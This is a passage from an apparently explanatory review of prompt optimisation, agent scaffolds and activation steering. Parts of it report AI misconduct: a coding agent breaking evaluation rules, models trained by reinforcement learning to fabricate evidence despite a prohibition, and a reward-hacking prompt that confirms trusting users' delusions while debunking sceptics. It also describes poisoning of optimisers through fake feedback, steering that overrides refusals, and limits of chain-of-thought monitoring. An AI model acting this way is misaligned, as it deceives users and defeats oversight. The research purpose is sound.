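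ACE's long playbook also more than doubled the input for each AppWorld test task, although providers charge less for text they have already processed and cached. Zhang and colleagues accept that some tasks need less advice. They suggest that short instructions often work better on HotpotQA, and that a single rule may be enough for a game with a fixed strategy.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's procedure as one of many possible ones, and has an agent revise the procedure along with the notes. It reports contexts ranging from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. It also reports higher accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts, though on the training tasks rather than a held-out test.

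### Which parts of the procedure matter?

The main version of ACE learns from one run at a time, so an unusual failure can lead to a poor edit. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) started from a simplified ACE and tested six additions, most modelled on techniques for training neural networks. They optimised playbooks for two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, using Claude Opus 4.6 as both the reflector and the playbook editor. They tested the playbooks on AppWorld's two test sets, the web research benchmark BrowseComp+, and RewardBench2, where the model ranks answers by quality.

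The researchers first added each component to ACE separately, then removed each one from a system that had all six. The last two columns of the table below show the change in score, averaged over the eight combinations of model and test.

| Component | How it works | Added to ACE | Removed from the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured diagnosis | The reflector must classify the failure, find its cause and identify what the playbook lacks | +3.5 | 0.0 |
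| Repeated runs | The agent attempts the same task several times, so the reflector can compare a success with a failure | +3.3 | −4.8 |
| Change log | The editor sees a running record of past edits and the reasons for them | +2.7 | −3.3 |
| Batching | Up to three failures inform each edit, instead of one | +0.9 | −4.0 |
| Failure replay | Failed tasks come back until the agent passes them consistently | +0.8 | −5.0 |
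| Annotated runs | The agent does each task a second time and cites the entries it consults | −0.7 | −2.6 |

The full system beat ACE by 3.2 points on average, about the same gain as adding only structured diagnosis or only repeated runs to ACE. But removing a component from the full system usually lowered the score. Adding failure replay alone to ACE helped little, yet removing it from the full system caused the largest average loss, so testing a component alone doesn't reliably show how much it helps in combination with others.

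The averages also depend on a few large changes, especially for Nano on RewardBench2. Repeated runs raised that score by 15.1 points, and without that result the average gain from repeated runs would be 1.6. Removing structured diagnosis from the full system raised the same score by 12.6 points, which cancelled the losses from removing it elsewhere. BrowseComp+ has only 150 test questions, so chance can easily move a score near 50% by four points.

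Vassilyev and colleagues conclude that a more precise diagnosis usually helps more than extra runs. Their best evidence is that structured diagnosis and the change log, which were among the most useful additions to ACE, require no extra runs of the agent. For the research agent, this would mean that the reflector decides whether a bad citation came from missing advice or from chance before anyone edits the playbook.

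In Vassilyev and colleagues' tests, the simplified ACE scored higher than GEPA in six of the eight combinations and tied in one. It did worse only for Nano on RewardBench2, where it lowered the score from 67.2 to 62.7 while GEPA raised it to 76.5. They think step-by-step rules interfered with a task that calls for judgement.

They also tested for forgetting by running the agent on the same 57 AppWorld tasks at each of the 30 updates. In every configuration, the agent solved each task at least once during training. But even in the most stable configuration, it failed an average of 12% of the tasks at each checkpoint after solving them within the previous five. Some of this is probably chance. If an agent with an unchanging playbook passed a task 80% of the time, it would still appear to have forgotten the task at about one checkpoint in five.

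The additions mattered more when the starting playbook was poor. When ACE and the full system both started with an empty playbook, ACE scored 44.2 on AppWorld's harder test set and the full system scored 72.4. With a high-quality starting playbook, the difference was only 0.9 points.

### Letting a coding agent edit the scaffold

In *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent (the optimiser) edits the whole program around another agent's model, including its prompts, tools and control flow. The optimiser can therefore fix a broken tool for opening pages, whereas a playbook can only advise the edited agent (the target) to open pages before citing them.

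In a typical round, the coding agent reads records of the target's failures, changes the code and asks for a new evaluation. VeRO saves every change as a snapshot in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. It also stores the score, errors and full run for each task, limits the number of evaluations, and blocks access to the held-out test data.

Ursekar and colleagues ran this procedure on five benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the target's model throughout. Their standard coding agent raised the target's average accuracy from 0.50 to 0.61. A version that could change only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters reached 0.54, as did GEPA. The gains came mostly from tasks that need tools. On a simulated retail service desk, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.55, so the scaffold can matter a lot even when the model stays the same. Scores on science and mathematics questions barely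 moved, and allowing up to four times as many evaluations did not help.

The coding agents still mostly edited prompts. Ursekar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the changes between successive evaluations, and found prompt edits in more than half of the attempts at every stage after the first. The variety of changes fell sharply after the first stage. The researchers suggest that the agents go back to prompts when more ambitious changes fail. Doing so may leave improvements undiscovered, since the version limited to prompts and settings gained much less.

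### Using the version history to debug an agent

A person can use VeRO's records to find when a fault appeared and what changed at that point. In one run, the coding agent gave a simple research agent a tool for verifying answers in several steps. The research agent then answered five more questions correctly on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step problems, but eight fewer out of 45 on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. After inspecting the change, Ursekar and colleagues concluded that the tool added unnecessary work to simple questions. With the snapshots, a person can test that explanation by removing only the tool and rerunning both sets of questions.

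The stored results for each task can also reveal problems that an average hides. Ursekar and colleagues ran three optimisations of an agent that works in a computer terminal, and scored each on the same 89 tasks:

| Version | Passed | Crashed or timed out | Newly passed | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 41 | | |
| Run A | 30 | 32 | 10 | 7 |
| Run B | 27 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Run C | 33 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

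Run B solved six tasks that had previously failed and failed six that had previously passed, so it looks like a failure if judged by pass rate alone. Three tasks went from passing to failing in all three runs, which makes them a good place to start looking for harmful changes.

Runs A and B both found a bug in the code that interprets the model's tool requests. The bug caused 11 of the original crashes, and fixing it removed all of them. But only three of those 11 tasks then passed in run A, and only one in run B. The rest failed in other ways. Run C had the best score, even though it left the bug in place and mainly shortened the prompts and tool descriptions. The bug was real, but it was not the main obstacle to a higher score. (There was one run per configuration, and the optimiser worked on the same tasks that produced the final scores.)

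A history of changes can suggest what caused a result but can't prove it. Run B rewrote the prompt, fixed the bug, changed the limit on tool output and added a warning about repeated commands. To find out which change broke a task, someone would have to test each version in between, or undo each change separately, and repeat each test several times. A full evaluation of this agent cost about $180, so checking every version would be expensive.

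Smaller changes would make the history easier to interpret, but they may limit the gains. In another experiment, one set of instructions required the coding agent to change one thing at a time and avoid complex new tools. The results varied less between runs than with more open-ended instructions, but the best runs were not as good. Because the instructions contained several restrictions, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the one-change rule.

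The record is trustworthy only if the coding agent can't interfere with the evaluation. Ursekar and colleagues also ran a coding agent without VeRO's controls. They instructed it in its prompt to respect the evaluation budget and leave the test answers alone, but nothing enforced these rules. They concluded that written rules were not enough to prevent violations.

### When the feedback is wrong

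ACE has no validation step, so it depends heavily on the reflector's ability to tell good runs from bad ones. On AppWorld, faulty code often produces an error message, and offline ACE did nearly as well without the correct answers as with them. A wrong label on FiNER produces no error message, and without the correct answers, offline ACE's gain there shrank from 7.6 points to 0.4. Online ACE finished 3.4 points below the model with no playbook. Dynamic Cheatsheet without the correct answers also did worse than no optimisation on both finance benchmarks.

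Occasional bad advice did much less harm. Zhang and colleagues told a reflector to give harmful lessons at regular intervals while ACE learned the FiNER task from correct answers. Accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1% when every fifth update was harmful, and dropped below the original 70.7% only when every update was. This may be because the good lessons outnumbered the bad ones. A reflector without access to the correct answers could instead repeat the same mistake throughout.

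Feedback can also change an agent's behaviour in ways that an accuracy test would miss. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used TextGrad to optimise a system prompt for GPT-4.1, with only harmful requests as training data. They measured attack success, the proportion of separate harmful requests that the model fulfilled. When the reward was a standard helpfulness score, attack success fell by 0.02 because the optimiser responded to the harmful requests by adding safety instructions.

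Manipulated feedback had a much larger effect. When the score secretly rewarded harmful answers, attack success rose by as much as 0.48 from a starting rate of 0.07, even though the optimiser was still instructed to improve helpfulness. A second optimiser, Trace, gave a similar result.

A badly chosen score could also make the model less safe, even without tampering. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness score with a correctness score, attack success rose by 0.18. They think the helpfulness score had also rewarded safety, so anyone who changes the reward may remove a protection without noticing.

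An attacker may not need access to the scoring system. In another experiment, attack success rose by 0.23 when users' requests included text that imitated feedback. A defence that highlighted the suspect text, so that the optimiser could distinguish it from genuine feedback, reduced the increase to 0.07.

These figures come from severe conditions, because each increase is based on the highest attack success at any of 50 optimisation steps and all the requests were harmful, unlike ordinary traffic. When only 10% of the data contained the false feedback, the increase was 0.10. The risk still matters for the research agent, because its reflector reads web pages that strangers control. If the reflector mistook part of a page for feedback, the resulting lesson could stay in the playbook long after the agent had closed the page.

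### When memory weakens safety

Agents can also become less safe without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful acts can weaken as an agent accumulates memory. Agents also sometimes introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. Even agents built on strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro had such problems.

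This could happen, for example, if an agent keeps whatever earned a good score and the score doesn't measure safety. Suppose users give the research agent higher ratings when it answers medical questions without warnings. It might record that warnings lower ratings, and each later high rating would make that entry look more useful. ACE's counters would not reveal the problem if they were based only on ratings.

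A safety test before deployment covers only the agent's original notes. An agent that keeps learning needs the same test at intervals, with its current memory in place. If the results get worse, operators can use a version history to restore an earlier memory and examine the entries added since.

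## How far can an optimised prompt steer an agent?

In the best-known comparison of the two, prompt optimisation mostly outperformed training. This may be surprising, because a prompt can only use abilities the model already has, whereas training can change the model itself.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and GRPO reinforces the first attempt. If all four score 0, they provide no training signal for GRPO, but a reflector could still read them to find out what went wrong.

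Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO for 500 steps. Each step used 12 attempts at each of four tasks, for a total of 24,000 rollouts per benchmark. GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per benchmark. Besides the four benchmarks described earlier, they used AIME-2025, which has 30 competition problems, and LiveBench-Math, a regularly updated collection of mathematics questions.

| Qwen3 8B | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
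|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 27.33 | 48.70 | 45.23 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.33 | 36.22 | 47.33 | 81.55 | 20.00 | 46.60 | 47.84 |
| GRPO | 43.33 | 35.88 | 38.67 | 86.66 | 38.00 | 51.26 | 48.91 |
| GEPA | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 32.00 | 51.95 | 54.85 |

GEPA beat GRPO on every benchmark except AIME-2025, where it scored 32.00 and GRPO scored 38.00. One plausible reason is that a prompt can specify which documents a search module should look for, but may add little to what a model has already learned about competition mathematics. The difference could also be chance, because it amounts to nine of the 150 test attempts (five per problem). GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math is even less informative, at less than one question out of about 123. The convincing results are on HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA led by 19 and 14 points on 300 test questions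 each.

GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and three on HoVer after 24,000 rollouts, so a better-tuned training run might have done more. Agrawal and colleagues did try several values for the learning rate and two other settings. They also trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which might have limited what GRPO could learn. When they trained all the weights on a simplified HoVer task, in which the model writes a single search query, they found a similar gap. This makes LoRA a less likely explanation, though they checked only one task.

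GEPA also had richer feedback than GRPO. Its reflector read text that named the missing documents, while GRPO received only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that success with few rollouts may come from richer feedback rather than any general advantage of prompts over weights. MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser that also learns from scores alone, provides a partial test. It averaged slightly less than GRPO but beat it by 12 points on HotpotQA and 9 on HoVer. Text feedback therefore can't fully explain GEPA's lead on the search tasks, although it may account for much of its lead elsewhere.

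GEPA's advantage is clearer in the number of rollouts it needs. It matched GRPO's best validation scores after between 243 and 1,179 rollouts, most of them used for validation. Agrawal and colleagues report the training rollouts separately for four of the tasks, and these ranged from 6 to 179. If an agent's rollouts take an hour or cost several dollars each, this could be reason enough to choose GEPA, even if training the model would eventually do better.

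### GEPA against other prompt optimisers

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with other prompt optimisers on GPT-4.1 Mini. Trace and TextGrad had the same starting prompts, data and scoring rules as GEPA, with a similar number of rollouts, but they could not use feedback on individual modules.

| GPT-4.1 Mini | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
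| Starting prompts | 38.00 | 47.79 | 46.33 | 78.57 | 49.33 | 58.20 | 53.03 |
| Trace | 60.33 | 51.19 | 46.00 | 74.18 | 45.33 | 60.74 | 56.30 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.00 | 49.15 | 48.33 | 83.37 | 51.33 | 61.84 | 58.67 |
| TextGrad | 62.33 | 48.64 | 47.67 | 85.68 | 46.67 | 63.84 | 59.14 |
| GEPA | 69.00 | 52.72 | 51.67 | 94.47 | 59.33 | 64.13 | 65.22 |

GEPA gained 12.2 points on average, twice as much as TextGrad. Its margin over TextGrad ranges from 0.3 points on LiveBench-Math to 12.7 on AIME-2025, which is again the smallest and noisiest test. All four optimisers gained at least 20 points on HotpotQA, so the starting prompt was evidently poor, and any of the four would have given much of the benefit.

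A prompt can steer a model especially far when the model lacks information that fits in the context. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs for a specialised AMD processor that it seems to have had little information about. With up to ten attempts at each program, its code used an average of 4.25% of the processor's vector capacity. A single prompt from GEPA raised this to 26.85%. The feedback during the search included passages from technical manuals that matched the errors in the code, so the optimiser could copy the relevant advice into the prompt. GEPA developed the prompt on the same programs used for the final score, so the experiment doesn't show how well the advice would work on new ones.

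### What later comparisons add

Results from other researchers are more mixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites Chang and Chen (2026), who found that a simpler method, Naive Prompt Optimization, was competitive and that GRPO did better on some tasks. It also cites a study in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes in a reward than methods that don't change the model's weights.

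*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3 8B at tic-tac-toe. The optimised prompt raised the model's Elo rating (a measure of playing strength), but the model remained well below a reference player called one_step. Its play also became much more repetitive, with the number of distinct games falling from 96 to 6 in 200 games against a simple rule-based opponent. Repetition may be harmless in tic-tac-toe, where a player who has found a good line has no reason to leave it, but it would be a fault in an agent that has to produce varied ideas or avoid being predictable.

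The paper concludes that closing the gap in skill requires changing the weights. That may be right, but one unsuccessful search is weak evidence for it, because the search may have missed a better prompt. *GFlowPO* (2026) reports a case where GEPA did miss one. On a task called Letters List, GEPA reached 77.0%, while GFlowPO, which trains the model that writes the prompts, reached 95.3%. *GFlowPO* chose this example to show its method's advantage, so it is a poor guide to how often GEPA falls short.

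Such results also depend on which model writes the prompts. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to write prompts, and compares it with GEPA and TextGrad. In that comparison, GEPA and TextGrad use a far stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write theirs. A strong model may put its own knowledge of a task into the prompt, and some of the executor's gain would then come from that knowledge.

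Prompt optimisation can also be combined with training, as in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which uses GEPA's prompts alongside GRPO. In its control runs, GRPO trains the model with the original prompt throughout. Experiments like this can show whether an optimised prompt still helps once the weights have changed, which a direct comparison of the two methods cannot show.

The evidence suggests only that a good prompt can improve a small model's performance more than a moderately sized training run can, on tasks with requirements that someone could write down. Agrawal and colleagues did not run GRPO on GPT-4.1 Mini, so their results don't show whether the same is true of larger models.

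### Prompting against activation steering

The usual form of activation steering is

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ sets its strength. This gives the engineer a dial to turn, which a sentence does not. On the other hand, a sentence can state conditions and exceptions that a single vector may not capture.

In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, prompting steered models better than methods that alter activations. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, are more favourable to activation methods, though their verdict depends on the task. They wanted agents that could stand in for people in social science experiments, where a researcher might need someone slightly more cautious than average. They compared prompts with two ways of steering Llama 3.3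 70B, an open model from Meta.

One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People or another model can label many of these features, and the researcher then turns one up or down. The other method uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the activations whether the model is about to choose, for example, the risky or the safe option. The direction that best separates the two cases becomes the steering vector.

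In the clearest test, the agent chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of $n$ tokens. (These tokens are play money.) The two options have the same average value when $n$ is 100. Without any intervention, the agent switched to the gamble at about 125, so it was mildly averse to risk. The interventions moved this switching point as follows:

| Intervention | Switching point |
|---|---|
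| None | about 125 |
| Prompt: "barely risky" persona | no effect |
| Prompt: "slightly risky" persona | 20–25 |
| Prompt: examples with reasoning, in any mix of risky and safe choices | 97–101 |
| Autoencoder features, moderate strength | gradual change from about 75 |
| Autoencoder features, higher strength | 65–70 |
| Probe | about 30 to 200, as chosen |

The "slightly risky" prompt had the strongest effect of the persona prompts, leading the agent to give up a guaranteed 50 tokens for a gamble worth about 10 on average. The worked examples moved the switching point to about 100 whether they showed risky or safe choices, perhaps because their reasoning led the agent to compare averages. With the probe, by contrast, Fan and colleagues could set the switching point to a chosen value with an average error of about two tokens.

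The prompts could move the agent further than the autoencoder could, but Fan and colleagues could not make them stop at a chosen point. It is unclear how much of this is a limitation of prompting, because they searched systematically for the right probe strength but wrote the prompts by hand. A fair test would also search for the prompts. A prompt optimiser could use the distance from the target switching point as its reward, and might find wording such as "take the gamble only if it pays at least 70".

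The advantage also shrank on other tasks. In the ultimatum game, the agent had to accept or reject another player's offer to share 100 tokens, and both got nothing if it refused. By changing the proportion of examples that accepted, Fan and colleagues shifted the lowest acceptable offer gradually between about 10 and 40 tokens, so here a prompt did work as a dial. (They treat acceptance as a sign of altruism, but a purely selfish player would also accept any offer above zero. The game is therefore a better test of control over behaviour than of control over altruism.)

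Prompting did best on creativity. When five judge models scored lists of uses for a brick, autoencoder steering lowered the average score by 0.23 points, while asking the model to reason first raised it by 1.52. When the task was to improve a stapler, steering raised the score by 0.45 points and the best prompt raised it by 0.59. Raising the probe's target from 3 to 9 increased creativity scores on the brick task from about 4.0 to 8.2. But GPT-5 assigned those scores and had also labelled the probe's training data, so the probe may partly have captured GPT-5's particular way of rating creativity.

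These results suggest that steering is most useful for producing a particular degree of a simple trait, and that prompts are at least as good for open-ended tasks. Fan and colleagues warn that too much steering produces nonsense, and that turning up one feature can affect others.

### Can a prompt reproduce the effect of steering?

Making a model behave in some way by steering its activations does not show that a sufficiently good prompt could do the same. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that no prompt can reproduce the internal state that steering creates, under assumptions discussed below. "Non-surjective" means that prompts cannot reach every internal state.

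A model accepts a finite number of prompts, while its activations can vary continuously. If a model's activation were a single number and it accepted only three prompts, with activations 1, 2.5 and 7, adding 0.3 to the first would give 1.3, which none of the prompts produces. Only a shift of exactly 1.5 or 6 would turn the first activation into one of the others. A real model accepts vastly more prompts, but each activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, all of which would have to match. A random vector drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of turning one prompt's activation into another's.

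Engineers do not pick steering vectors at random, however. They usually take a set of prompts that show the desired trait and a set that do not, and subtract one average activation from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} r(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{y \in D_-} r(y)$$

Here $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the two sets, $|D_+|$ and $|D_-|$ are their sizes, and $r(x)$ is the model's activation at the last token of prompt $x$. If each set held a single prompt, $v$ would be the difference between their activations, and adding it to the activation of the prompt in $D_-$ would give exactly the activation of the prompt in $D_+$. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set.

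Mishra and colleagues take any two different prompts and define $g(\Theta)$ as the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the ordinary activation of the other, where $\Theta$ is the model's weights. The model's components are smooth enough to make $g$ an analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a line has no area. To rule out the first possibility, they need only one choice of weights, however artificial, for which the distance is not zero, and they construct such weights for every case. A model with randomly initialised weights therefore has zero probability of an exact match. They rely on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues to extend the result to trained models.

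They also consider a vector designed to force a match at one token. The activations still almost surely differ at the next token, so a single match would not make the rest of the run the same.

The theorem also assumes that the two sets include prompts of different lengths and that neither set has a position at which all its prompts contain the same token. Mishra and colleagues say that practical sets meet these conditions, but the second is doubtful for chat models, which usually wrap every prompt in the same opening and closing tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since much of what the prompts share should cancel in the subtraction, but the proof as written does not cover that case. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Mishra and colleagues found similar results when they tested a heavily rounded version of one model, but the theorem does not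 apply to it.

### Matching a state and matching behaviour

The theorem rules out an exact match between internal states, but a prompt might still produce the steered behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close a prompt can come to an exact match for later work. Their theorem builds on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Even a slight rewording of a question therefore almost surely changes the model's internal state, though the answer may be exactly the same.

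One of their own experiments illustrates the distinction. They showed Llama 3.2 1B a text it had produced under steering and told it to copy the text. It copied the text word for word, but its activations did not match those from the steered run. The behaviour was identical only in the sense that the output was the same, since copying a text is different from composing it.

Another experiment used a steering vector that made the models less likely to refuse requests. Mishra and colleagues tried to get the same effect by putting up to 64 examples of compliance in the prompt. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model refused less often. But its activations moved further from those of the steered model as the number of examples grew, so prompting and steering produced similar behaviour through different activations.

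They also searched for prompts directly, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and comparing the resulting activation with the steered one. The search recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but on three small models it failed at the first token for every steered prompt they tried. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced the unsteered behaviour. The search assumed that a matching prompt would have the same length as the original, so it could not find a longer one.

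A preliminary attempt with GEPA rewarded prompts for reproducing a steered response. The resulting prompts typically quoted part of the response and included an instruction to repeat it. In the example given, Llama 3.1 8B refused anyway. Soft prompts of 1 to 15 vectors also failed to reproduce the steered responses, as did the real words closest to those vectors. The theorem does not cover soft prompts, because their vectors can vary continuously, so the evidence that they fail is purely experimental. All these attempts aimed to reproduce one particular response, which is much harder than changing behaviour in general, so their failure is weak evidence that no prompt would produce the same kind of answer.

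Some evidence points to a real gap in behaviour between steering and prompting. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist interference with its activations. A simple prompt-based attack never got the model to comply with harmful requests, but steering its activations succeeded on 91% of them. This was only one simple attack, and an optimised prompt might have worked. Still, the result supports their advice to measure a model's weakness to steering separately from its weakness to prompts. Likewise, if steering stops the research agent's bad citations, its designer still has to test whether any prompt can do so.

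### Does the effect of a prompt last?

As long as a model's weights stay the same, a prompt affects each run anew. But developers often continue to train their models, and the training may favour behaviour that the prompt forbids.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* tested this with Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The model played a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and had three turns to persuade a second model, the juror, to convict. It was supposed to use only the evidence provided. Training with GRPO rewarded it for the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for the correct format. With a juror model that began at 10%, training raised the average shift in that probability from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial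 to more than six.

The researchers then added guidance to the prompt, defining 31 acceptable persuasion strategies and 11 misaligned ones, such as fabrication and threats. Before any training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. During training, both models quickly returned to the misaligned strategies, even though the guidance was still in the prompt. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was prohibited and then used it anyway.

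The reward did not depend on following the guidance, so GRPO made runs that ignored it more likely whenever they persuaded the juror better. Fine-tuning the models on honest examples before GRPO initially reduced misaligned strategies by more (between 16% and 45%), but most of that benefit also faded. In a separate experiment, the models learned to recognise fabricated claims almost perfectly but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before, because they had no incentive to act on what they knew.

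Changing the reward worked better. The researchers kept the guidance and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy a judge model detected. Against a juror who starts at 10%, the largest possible gain from persuasion is 0.9, so three such strategies would cancel it. Over 200 training steps, misaligned strategies fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. The models also became less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. Their effect on the juror grew by about 25%, compared with roughly 75% and 130% in the original runs. The researchers used the same judge model to apply the penalty and measure the result, so some of the improvement may consist of strategies that it missed.

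The hand-written guidance in this study had a small effect to begin with. A prompt optimised for honesty might have a larger effect and keep it for longer, but training would put the same pressure on it if dishonesty were still rewarded. If the designer of the research agent trained its weights on scores from the careless judge, an instruction to reopen each page before citing it could stop working in the same way, even if the prompt stayed the same. The designer would have to retest the instruction after every round of training.

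## Can an optimised prompt show what a reward function teaches?

In the persuasion study, reinforcement learning taught models to invent evidence. The researchers had to infer this from the arguments the models produced, because nobody could read it in the models' billions of weights. If they had optimised a prompt for the same reward, what the reward taught would have been written in a page or two of text. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll propose using prompt optimisers to reveal what a reward teaches. They run GEPA on a reward, read the prompt it returns, and look for strategies that the reward's designer did not intend.

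Their argument has three steps:

1. The optimiser changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone, so whatever the system has learned must be in the prompt.
2. A language model writes the prompt, so it will probably put what it has learned into plain English.
3. A person who reads the prompt can therefore find the reward hacking and delete it.

They use the term "legible learning" for any method that stores what it learns in a form people can read. Rewriting a scaffold and optimising a prompt would both count. Such methods are also practical for developers, who can reuse a text file with next year's model, whereas learned vectors usually work only with the model that produced them.

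The main alternative is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor (a person or another model) reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of reward hacking. Biddulph and Carroll list several weaknesses. Models sometimes run without writing any reasoning, and they may drift into reasoning that nobody can follow. A model also doesn't have to write down a decision it can make in a single pass through its network, such as whether to agree with a user. Cheating on a coding test usually takes planning, so it is more likely to appear in the text. A monitor sees reasoning only for the tasks that come up, so a strategy for rare inputs can stay hidden until one arrives. And when a monitor catches a hack, it can't remove that strategy from the weights while keeping the useful ones. These weaknesses now matter more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra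 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading it.

### Three rewards with known loopholes

Biddulph and Carroll built three environments, each a set of tasks with a deliberately flawed reward:

| Environment | Task | What the flawed reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. | Copying the hint if there is one, and answering correctly otherwise |
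| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with mistaken or speculative beliefs. Notes from past conversations show whether each user follows AI advice uncritically. | Agreeing with trusting users and correcting sceptical ones |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, such as ROCK to ROLL to DICE, then criticise the result. | Claiming that every link is sound, because a judge model reads the criticism and may reject the links it mentions |

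The researchers planted the loopholes themselves, so they could check whether a prompt described the right one. This limits the evidence, because someone auditing a real reward doesn't know which of forty instructions is the exploit, or whether there is one. Biddulph and Carroll say much work remains to show that the approach works in realistic training environments.

### A prompt that sorts users by credulity

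The clearest result comes from Targeted Sycophancy. One of the optimised system prompts instructs the model to scan its notes on the user and classify the user as a "Skeptic" or a "Believer". A Skeptic consults doctors or lawyers, checks facts and follows regulations. A Believer adopts advice "as-is", acts without review or rejects outside opinions. The prompt instructs the model to treat a Skeptic's suspicion as a delusion or a reaction to stress, citing psychology and neuroscience, and to confirm a Believer's suspicion as objectively true, citing covert surveillance or quantum mechanics.

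The prompt includes sample replies to users who suspect someone is watching them. The sceptical user, who is worried about tracking devices in some tiles, gets an explanation of how the brain finds patterns in noise and advice to consult a mental health professional. The trusting user is told that industrial surveillance is a "documented reality" and that signal-blocking pouches may help.

The reflector worked out this policy from scored examples. It also picked up a part of the reward that was not a loophole. The optimised prompts often direct sceptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward for those users included a criterion that the reply suggest talking to a human. A reader who hadn't seen the scoring rule could have guessed that criterion from the prompt.

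Much of the prompt, however, concerns style. It bans section headers and specifies bold text at the start of most paragraphs, a greeting and a closing line. These searches often produce long prompts. *PrefPO*, which introduces another optimiser, found that existing methods produced prompts 14.7 times their original length, or with 34% repetitive content. Hacks are easier to overlook in such prompts, so Biddulph and Carroll developed a way to shorten optimised prompts automatically by removing the parts that do not contribute to the reward. The shortened sycophancy prompt contains little more than the two types of user, the kind of evidence to cite to each, and an instruction to give professional-sounding advice that matches the chosen version of reality.

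Shortening a prompt makes it easier to read and better evidence, because the instructions that remain probably matter to the reward. But it can also remove plain statements of the policy if the reward doesn't depend on them. The full sycophancy prompt contains blunt orders, in capitals, to "DEBUNK" or "VALIDATE". The shortened version omits them, presumably because the other lines were enough to produce the behaviour, though the policy is still obvious. In another prompt, shortening could remove the only clear statement of a hack and keep an example that has the same effect, so it is safer to read both versions.

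### Prompts compared with chains of thought

Biddulph and Carroll also trained models on the same three rewards with reinforcement learning. They compared prompts and trained models that had similar hacking rates, across a range of rates. They checked whether each GEPA prompt described the hack and whether each trained model's chain of thought mentioned it.

In all three environments, most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking, while trained models with similar hacking rates mentioned it less consistently. In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's claims, but they very rarely mentioned that the user's trust affected the answer. When the untrained model followed the GEPA prompt, its chain of thought also explained the strategy clearly. Biddulph and Carroll summarise these results without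 rates or sample sizes, so their summary supports the direction of the difference but not any particular size.

The comparison favours prompts in two ways. First, Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack the reward without reasoning about it, which is where chain-of-thought monitoring is weakest. The difference might be much smaller for an agent that has to plan how to defeat a set of software tests. Second, a system prompt has to explain a general policy well enough for another model to carry it out, while a chain of thought only has to help the model reach its next answer.

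The two texts also describe different systems. The GEPA prompt describes how the prompted model hacks, and the model trained by reinforcement learning may be doing something else. A developer who deploys the trained model still has to monitor it. The developer can learn from the prompt that the reward function rewards a certain hack, which is a good reason to test the trained model for it.

### What an optimised prompt leaves out

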